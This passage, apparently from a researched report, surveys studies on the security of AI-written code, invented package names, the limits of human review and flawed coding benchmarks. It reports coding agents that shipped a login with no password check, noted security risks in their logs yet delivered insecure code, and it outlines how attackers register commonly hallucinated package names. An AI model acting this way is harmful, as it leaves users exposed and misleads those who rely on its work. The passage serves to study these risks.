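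Claude Sonnet 4 in the agent framework SWE-agent produced working code for 57 percent of the tasks, the best functional result of the 12 combinations tested. Only 11.8 percent of its solutions were both working and secure. At those rates, a user who made 100 such requests and accepted everything that worked would have 57 new features, about 45 of which would fail the security tests.

Every task in SusVibes is one that a human programmer got wrong at some point, so the original human attempts would score zero on security. Because the tasks were selected this way, the results don't show that four-fifths of all generated code is insecure or whether models are worse than people. They do show that when a feature is easy to implement insecurely, passing the functional tests is very weak evidence that the code avoids the vulnerability.

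Warnings helped only a little. The agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. When the researchers also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, Claude's rate of secure solutions rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. When the agent instead had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, the rate rose to 14.5 percent, but the rate of working solutions fell from 57 to 50 percent. The agent chose about seven types per task and still often missed the right one.

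BaxBench, another benchmark from 2025, has models write the whole back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles the data. The testers then attack the running program. In the first published results, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62 percent of the programs right, and on average attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but the testers can miss flaws, so von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, describe such results as an upper bound on how secure the code is.

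They also worried that published benchmarks would end up in models' training data, so they had GPT-5 generate 40 new scenarios with tests and attacks. They kept an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable program and failed against a repaired copy. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results followed the same trends as on BaxBench, and the hardest scenarios were difficult even for the best models.

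### Whether newer models write safer code

Until recently, the usual view was that newer models wrote code no more secure than older ones did. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Wessling's finding that 45 percent of AI-generated samples failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. *Is AI Coding Safe?*, a post by the security company Endor Labs with results up to March 2026, similarly concluded that coding agents were "not getting better at writing safe code".

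The company's later figures are different. Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks and tells the agents to follow good security practice. The older results below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the four newest come from two posts by an Endor Labs researcher, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The last column shows the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones.

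| Agent | Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
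| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, Claude became much better at writing code that works, but the share of that working code that was secure barely changed. This pattern was behind the earlier pessimism. With Opus 5 the secure share more than doubled, so at least some of the recent progress is in security. OpenAI's models started from a higher share and have gained less, from 35 to 42 percent. On these tasks newer models write safer code, but more than half of the working solutions from the best model still fail the security tests.

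These figures come from Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents. Low scores are therefore good for its business, though that would not explain why it reports a rise. Endor Labs also revises its scores. Fable 5.1's fell from 37.4 percent on 4 September to 36.9 percent four days later, and GPT-5.4's rose from 17.3 to 21.8 percent between two versions of the table. Each agent attempts each task only once, so differences of two or three points mean little.

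A more serious problem is that the tasks come from public repairs, which a model may have seen in training or may find in the project's history. Endor Labs uses an LLM to judge suspicious cases and removes credit for those the LLM confirms. This lowers Opus 5 from 46.4 to 32.4 percent secure and leaves Astra's score unchanged. If the judging misses some remembered answers, the table overstates the progress. The judging could also remove credit for solutions that the model would have found on its own, which would understate the progress.

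One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved illustrates the improvement. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, used to serve its error log as a plain file, which skipped the login check and let anyone on the network read it. The agent spent 38 turns reading the project, including its login and file-serving code, before it edited anything, and then made the log require a login. The request did not mention that plain files skip the check, so the agent could learn this only from code elsewhere in the project.

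### Flaws in applications already online

SusVibes tests additions to large, established projects, but most vibe coders start from nothing. To study what vibe coders had put online, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that showed traces of Claude Code or Lovable and in which AI had written at least 90 percent of the code. They found 9,041 projects, of which 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and took a random sample of 200 of these applications. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws in the sample. The researchers removed duplicates and false alarms, and then two of them checked each remaining candidate against the code and the live site. They kept the 1,186 vulnerabilities that both judged exploitable.

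Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 percent) had at least one vulnerability. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. Broken access control, the kind of failure that exposed Moltbook's database, affected 64 percent of the applications. Injection, the category that includes the attack on the search box, affected 54 percent.

More than half of the vulnerabilities (658) arose because the request did not state a rule that safe code needed, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. In one application, the agent left a comment in the login code to add the password check later and "for now, just log them in". Nobody added the check, so the code let in anyone who gave a registered email address. In another, the agent followed the project's instructions to protect a secret key so that it could go into the shared code, using a Caesar cipher, which shifts each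 character by a fixed number of places. A competent reader would have noticed either problem within seconds.

The researchers then tried to reproduce 70 of the flaws. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same function three times under each of eight set-ups.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, with a short request | 25.7% |
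| The same, adding that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| The same, with a set of security instructions installed in the agent | 11.9% |
| The same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| The same, asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The same, with a detailed technical request | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, with the short request | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, with the short request | 26.2% |

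The detailed request did worst. Deng and colleagues infer from the agents' logs that the agents followed the technical instructions more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. A long specification that omits the security rules may therefore be worse than a short one. The flaw came back in 55 of Sol's 210 runs and in 54 of Terra's, a difference too small to show that Sol did worse. But the result suggests that a stronger model from the same generation does not always help.

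Adding "ready for production" cut the rate by more than half, whereas naming the exact weakness did little in SusVibes. This may be because the models in this experiment were about a year newer and many of the flaws were cruder than a fake password check. The SusVibes agents had also received a security reminder from the start, so further hints had less to add. The phrase is worth including in a prompt, though the flaw still appeared in one run out of nine.

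In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent noted the risk in its log but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment attached. A programmer reading the code would see the comment and act on it, but a vibe coder, who doesn't read the code, would miss it.

The framework an application is built on may affect its security as much as the model that writes the code. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application in two code bases, from prompts that described the features but not the security requirements. They then ran 33 attacks on the results and concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework. The test was small, with only 12 sessions, but the finding is consistent with the case of Lovable, where one unsafe default affected many sites.

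### Packages that do not exist

Programmers write only part of their software and install the rest as packages of code that other people publish in a public registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python. One command downloads a package by name, and anyone can register a name that nobody has taken.

Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, for much the same reason that they invent citations. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it is missing from the registry, or if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learned about it. The paper also separates answers to questions that mention a fictional package from cases where the model comes up with the name unprompted. The unprompted cases are more worrying because the user has done nothing to cause the error and has no reason to expect it.

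Suppose the club's organiser wants to load times from a digital stopwatch, and the model's code calls for a package named "club-stopwatch" that does not exist. The installation fails, the organiser pastes the error into the chat, and the model tries something else, which wastes a minute. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit such errors by collecting the output of popular models on a large scale, noting which invented package names come up often, and registering them. If the attacker has registered "club-stopwatch" with malicious code inside, the next organiser's installation succeeds, and the attacker's code can run on that person's computer.

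Once someone registers the package name, the installation no longer fails, and the user loses the only warning. Checking that the package exists no longer helps, just as it didn't help that Alaska's replacement citation led to a real study. The user has to find out who published the package, when, and whether anyone else relies on it.

The attack works best if models invent the same package names repeatedly, so researchers have collected these names in bulk. According to *PackMonitor*, Spracklen and colleagues put roughly 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and gathered more than a million package recommendations. More recently, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they recommended were invented. Some modules come with Python and need no installation, so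 they may be missing from the registry. Counting them as invented would have raised the figure to 32.3 percent.

Rates this high may not apply to the models most people use. One of the eight has only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it produced were invented. A model that small can run on a laptop and is far weaker than those behind Claude Code or Codex. Letting the models look up relevant information before answering cut the average rate from 24.7 to 11.5 percent, which suggests that much of the problem comes from making them answer from memory.

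Agents that run their own code may also correct an invented name without the user knowing. Deng and colleagues traced only 13 of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to inventions of any kind, and they explain that most such errors break the program and so get fixed. In one case that was not fixed, the program called an encryption function that does not exist. The surrounding code handled the error and kept running, so the application continued to store secrets without effective encryption. An agent that installs packages by itself could similarly miss an invented package name if an attacker has registered it, because the installation may not produce the error that would otherwise let the agent recover. The user may never have seen the name either.

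### Comparisons with code written by people

Most studies don't measure how often people make the same mistakes as models, so we can't use them to judge what models have changed. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reviews the research and finds that benchmark studies typically lack a matched human baseline. Studies of code in repositories are more realistic, but they don't compare each piece of AI code with a human version of the same function.

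The 91 percent figure for vibe-coded applications has no human baseline. The same auditors did not check 200 hand-written sites by amateurs, where they might also have found many flaws. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64 percent of their sample, and they cite a rate of 3.74 percent from OWASP, a foundation that tracks web security. They warn against comparing the two rates directly because the datasets differ so much in scope and method. Some of the 17-fold difference must come from how hard each group looked.

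The measured rate also depends on whether a study counts files or applications. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 GitHub files explicitly credited to AI tools, more than 90 percent of them to ChatGPT, and found no identifiable weakness in 87.9 percent. This can be consistent with 91 percent of applications having a vulnerability, because an application has many files. If each file had an independent 12 percent chance of a weakness, an application of 20 files would have a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. The share of files with a weakness was 16 to 18.5 percent for Python and about 9 percent for JavaScript. This study has no human baseline either, and it covers only files whose authors chose to mention the tool.

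*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The generated code was simpler and more repetitive, and more likely to contain unused parts or leftover debugging code. The human code had more problems that make software hard to maintain, but the generated code had more high-risk vulnerabilities. This is the most direct evidence here that models have written less secure code than people, though all three models predate the improvement in Endor Labs' figures.

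*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examines code in actual use, covering changes to the 1,000 most prominent GitHub repositories between 2022 and 2025 and more than 7,000 changes linked to known vulnerabilities. The researchers built a detector to tell AI-written code from human code, so some labels will be wrong. Some families of weakness were over-represented in the code labelled as AI-written. However, people mostly used AI for routine work such as tests, documentation and code that connects other parts, and wrote the core logic and security-critical settings themselves. Because the two groups of code did different jobs, a raw comparison doesn't establish whether a model would do worse than a person at the same task.

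The study also found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, which it attributes to their use of the same models. An attacker who has broken into one of these projects will therefore know what to try on the others. The problem is not entirely new, since programmers have long copied bad examples from websites and textbooks.

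## Why human review misses errors

A careful reader could have caught many of the faults described so far, such as the invented studies in South Africa's draft AI policy and the login code that checked no password. Google, DOGE and the government of the United Arab Emirates all say people approve what their models write. But reviewers miss errors when they have too much to read, trust the text too much, or don't understand the subject well enough to see what is wrong.

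### More drafts than reviewers can read

Suppose an office receives N drafts, a share d of them contain a serious fault, and its reviewers catch a share r of the faulty ones. The number of faulty drafts that get through is:

escaped errors = N × d × (1 − r)

Suppose an office receives 100 drafts, 10 percent of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of the faulty ones. Two faulty drafts get through. Then chatbots double the number of drafts to 200, with the same error rate. The reviewers have half as long for each draft and catch only 60 percent of the faulty ones, so 8 get through, four times as many as before.

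To get back to 2, the reviewers would have to catch 90 percent of the faulty drafts in half the time per draft. If they still caught only 60 percent, the share of faulty drafts would instead have to fall to 2.5 percent. A much better model could make up for hurried reviewers. But the formula counts all serious faults equally, and hurried readers will probably miss the subtle ones first.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The median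 change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table converts the study's rounded percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
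|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The company relied on AI reviewers to fill the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since good code may need no comment. But reviewers seem less likely to have read everything closely, because the changes were getting longer and each reviewer had twice as many as before.

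If thinner review had let through much more broken code, programmers would have had to undo more changes by reverting them. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 percent. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is real evidence against the worry, because people tend to notice broken code in daily use, and the records cover ten months after the target was announced.

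The flat revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and a missing access rule like Moltbook's can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. It also leaves out faults that a team may repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, although He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, so developers had more bad changes to undo even though reverts became a smaller fraction of their work. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out problems that develop more slowly.

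Data from other companies look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites figures from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 their individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. He and colleagues studied a company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. They treat its gains as an upper bound, so it may also have coped better than most. But Faros sells measurements of engineering work, and its customers may be unusual too.

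The evidence points more to a shortage of time than to careless attitudes towards AI code. In the company's records, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they waited about 20 percent longer between the first review and the merge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific people whose work gets little review can produce such a gap, even if everyone else's AI code is reviewed as often as their other code.

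AI-generated code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and interviews suggested that rising review volume was one reason. A reviewer who reads an AI summary instead of the code has less to read, but will miss any fault the summary leaves out.

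### When checking takes longer than writing

A fast first draft doesn't guarantee that the whole job is faster. Delegation saves no time when:

generating + checking + (chance of repair × repair time) > writing it oneself

Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer could write a short bill in 120 minutes. Getting a draft from a model takes 5 minutes, and checking every definition and citation takes 60. Half the drafts need another 120 minutes of repair, because she has to work out what the sponsor wanted and rewrite the main provision. The expected total is 5 + 60 + 0.5 × 120 = 125 minutes, which is 5 minutes longer than writing the bill herself. If only a quarter of the drafts need repair and each repair takes 60 minutes, the expected total falls to 80 minutes and she saves 40.

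She can save far more time by checking less. If she only proofreads for 10 minutes, she might find something to repair in one draft out of twenty, for an average of 5 + 10 + 0.05 × 120 = 21 minutes per draft. On her timesheet, the model looks almost six times as fast as she is, but most of the faulty drafts have gone out unrepaired, and someone else will have to deal with the errors. The work can also be split between people from the start. If a congressional staffer spends the 5 minutes and the House's drafting lawyers do the checking and repairs, the staffer may find the chatbot quick while the lawyers' workload grows.

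Figures for software as a whole suggest that much of the time saved in writing code is lost before release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40 percent. Adding interactive coding agents brought the cumulative increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The effect shrank at each later stage. An MIT Sloan article of September 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports an increase in releases of only 30 percent. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

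Their explanation is that AI and human effort complement each other, so the slower of the two holds back the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that if AI work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human work, producers shift the mix towards AI by only about 2.5 percent. The economists' standard formula for combining two inputs shows how strong a limit this is. Let A be the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1, and suppose for illustration that they matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25,

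output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the AI work triples and the human work stays the same, output rises by about 24 percent. Even unlimited AI work could raise output by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues' results don't isolate the time spent on review, because the human work they cover also includes deciding what to build, testing and marketing. But a manager who sees code piling up before release will be tempted to remove the human steps that delay it. If review is one of those steps, N rises and r falls at the same time in the formula for escaped errors.

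### Trust in a fluent answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the machine did not flag. A lawyer who copies a wrong section number from a chatbot's draft makes an error of commission. If the draft never mentions the District of Columbia and the lawyer therefore fails to ask what happens to it, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because nothing on the page looks wrong.

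In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave tested how people react to a chatbot's mistakes. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. One group worked alone, and another could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

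The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80 percent of the time and were more confident than those who worked alone. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". It was partly excusable, because chatbots usually get such puzzles right and nobody had warned the participants that this one was faulty. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes an account of the study, which says that the researchers do not consider surrender inherently irrational and that people who scored highly on separate reasoning tests overruled the faulty chatbot more often.

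A later experiment, also reported by The Next Web, used a model that was usually wrong on the questions, so that relying on it could not be explained as sensible delegation. Participants without AI answered 27 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 9 percent for those with it. Those without AI admitted they didn't know 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those with it. Paying AI users for good performance raised their correct answers to 16 percent and their admissions of not knowing to 8 percent, so laziness can explain only part of the effect.

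Doctors have taken part in tests that resemble professional work more closely than puzzles do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a physician had the right answer and the model offered a wrong one, the physician switched to it about 35 percent of the time.

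Physicians gave up a correct answer for incorrect advice 65 percent of the time when the advice had a supporting citation, but only 8 percent of the time when it had none. They also accepted good advice more often when it came with a citation, 77 percent of the time against 34. The comparison sorts the model's answers by whether a citation supported them, so the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways. Still, it helps explain why invented references are so dangerous in a regulation or policy paper. A busy official treats a reference as a sign that someone has checked the claim, but a model can produce a reference without checking anything.

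Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. An official who has approved ten good drafts in a row is in a similar position when the eleventh contains a mistake.

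Other studies of experts are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. All four that found no bias tested experts on work like their own. Three of the nine ran similar tests and found only weak evidence of bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A legislative lawyer who will have to defend a bill under their own name should therefore do better than an anonymous online worker.

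However, the bias could be worse for legal drafts. People defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and checking a statutory cross-reference means opening another statute and working out how the two fit together. Heavy workloads may also worsen the bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks more often under cognitive load. The evidence on time pressure itself is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). If cognitive load affects reviewers of drafts this way, the fall from 80 to 60 percent in the illustration would come partly from misplaced trust and not only from lack of time.

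*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Before opening a chatbot's draft of a bill, a lawyer could therefore write down who should benefit, who pays and which existing laws must change. This takes time, but it gives the lawyer something to check the draft against.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

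People can also misjudge how much an AI tool is helping them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. METR collected 246 real tasks from them, averaging about two hours each, and randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

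The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39 and 38 percent.

The trial fits the condition for wasted delegation quite well. The programmers knew their code intimately, so they could write it quickly themselves, and the projects set high standards, so a merely plausible answer was not enough. The measured time included any revisions that a reviewer demanded. The trial was small, its participants may not be typical, and they used tools from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues say that it doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or predict what later models will do.

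METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that this time AI cut task time by 18 percent for the original group and by 4 percent for the newcomers. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. The ranges run from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the original group, and from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the newcomers.

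Selection probably caused the study to underestimate these gains. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. METR thinks programmers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 20 percent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

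The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

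Anyone deciding how much to check a model's work, or whether to use the model at all, has to weigh the time it saves against the time spent on repairs. Even programmers with years of experience can think a model saves them time when it slows them down, so a legislator's impression that a chatbot saves time is also weak evidence. Misjudging the time saved is a different mistake from overlooking a fault, but it can distort both decisions.

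### Text that nobody understands

Writing a draft teaches the writer about its subject. A lawyer who drafts a tax credit must learn how it interacts with existing credits, and will remember some of this when a colleague proposes an amendment a year later. Someone who accepts a finished draft can skip that work and miss what it teaches. This is one reason to take seriously the Transportation Department staff who feared becoming proofreaders of machine text.

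*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) reports a small experiment at MIT in which people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Shortly afterwards, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. People can forget the exact words of an essay and still understand its argument, and these essays had no consequences for anyone. But a legislator who remembers that little of a bill will struggle to explain it at a committee hearing.

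*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, measured understanding more directly. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz on the same material right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better than those who had it do the work, though they may have been more curious to begin with.

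People in this position may not realise how little they have learned. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which people who got fluent help from a model felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. A reviewer who wrongly feels well informed will approve the draft, when they would have asked a colleague if they had felt lost.

The loss matters for teams as well as individuals. He and colleagues note that code review spreads knowledge through a team in addition to finding defects. A reviewer who approves a function without asking why it checks the password twice may not learn how the login works. When that code fails two years later, the team may have nobody who knows why it was written that way. He and colleagues also cite the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who calls these accumulating gaps in understanding and purpose "cognitive and intent debt", because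 the team saves effort now and has to make it up later.

However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which code written with AI help was no harder for other programmers to develop further than code written without it. If the code is clear enough, a newcomer can perhaps learn from it what the people who wrote it never did. The claim that long reliance on AI erodes existing skills has less support, since the paper that He and colleagues cite for it offers a conceptual framework, not an experiment. The evidence in medicine has similar gaps. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes fears that trainee doctors will stop forming their own diagnoses, but many of the warnings come from opinion papers and surveys.

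The short-term experiments still give reason to worry about where future reviewers will come from. Today's senior drafters and programmers learned by having their own mistakes corrected. If a model writes the first drafts from now on, the next generation of reviewers will need another way to learn to recognize errors.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has argued that requiring a person to oversee a government algorithm can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argues that the requirement makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can defend buying the system by saying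 that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

Green has continued to stress the practical constraints on reviewers. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his remark that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. The cancelled humanities grants partly fit his argument, because the acting chairman's review made the process look supervised without changing the outcome.

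Green's first premise is open to dispute. The studies of experts doing familiar work suggest that people can oversee a machine better than he allows, at least when they have the knowledge and a reason to care. The physicians who used an LLM also did much better than they had alone, but this doesn't show that they improved on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Reviewers can make better decisions with a machine than without it and still miss the machine's mistakes.

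Green's second claim, about blame, also depends on the law. The court in the grants case did not let the government blame ChatGPT, and an agency that knows it will be held responsible for every sentence has some reason to review carefully. Green was also writing before ChatGPT existed, mostly about systems that score or classify people. An official who gets a risk score can do little except accept or reject it, but a lawyer reviewing a draft can rewrite one bad clause and keep the rest.

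Agencies still need human review under Green's argument, since an unreviewed draft would pass on every fault the model made. He proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. For AI-drafted rules, an agency could gather that evidence by planting known errors in a batch of drafts and counting how many its reviewers find. It could then compare this measured value of r with the number of drafts it plans to send its reviewers.

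## Automatic checking with tests, proofs and law written as code

A computer can check the thousandth draft as thoroughly as the first, so automatic checks could help reviewers who have too much to read. Most of these checks compare a draft with something a person has already stated, such as the right answer for a given input. This suits code better than law, because people can often say exactly what a program should do, while legislators may disagree about what a law should do or leave part of it vague on purpose.

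### Tests

A test checks only the inputs that someone chose. A ticket machine may pass tests that it charges a passenger aged 64 and lets one aged 65 travel free, yet still wrongly charge a passenger aged 100 because it keeps only the last two digits of an age.

A test can also repeat the mistake it should catch. If a model misreads the request as "over 65" and writes both the program and its tests, the test for a 65-year-old will check for a full fare, and the program will pass.

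Researchers have studied the tests in coding benchmarks more closely than other tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems, each based on a real bug in an open-source Python project. A model receives the project's code and a description of the bug, and changes the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4 percent).

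In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the description, so the same function under another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things nobody had requested. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

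OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed, so 59.4 percent is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, but the audit did not cover 362 of the 500.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The best models' score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 percent, so roughly ten points of the 80.3 must have come from broken tasks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable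 tasks at 15 to 24 percent. That count covers ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests, which may be why it is lower.

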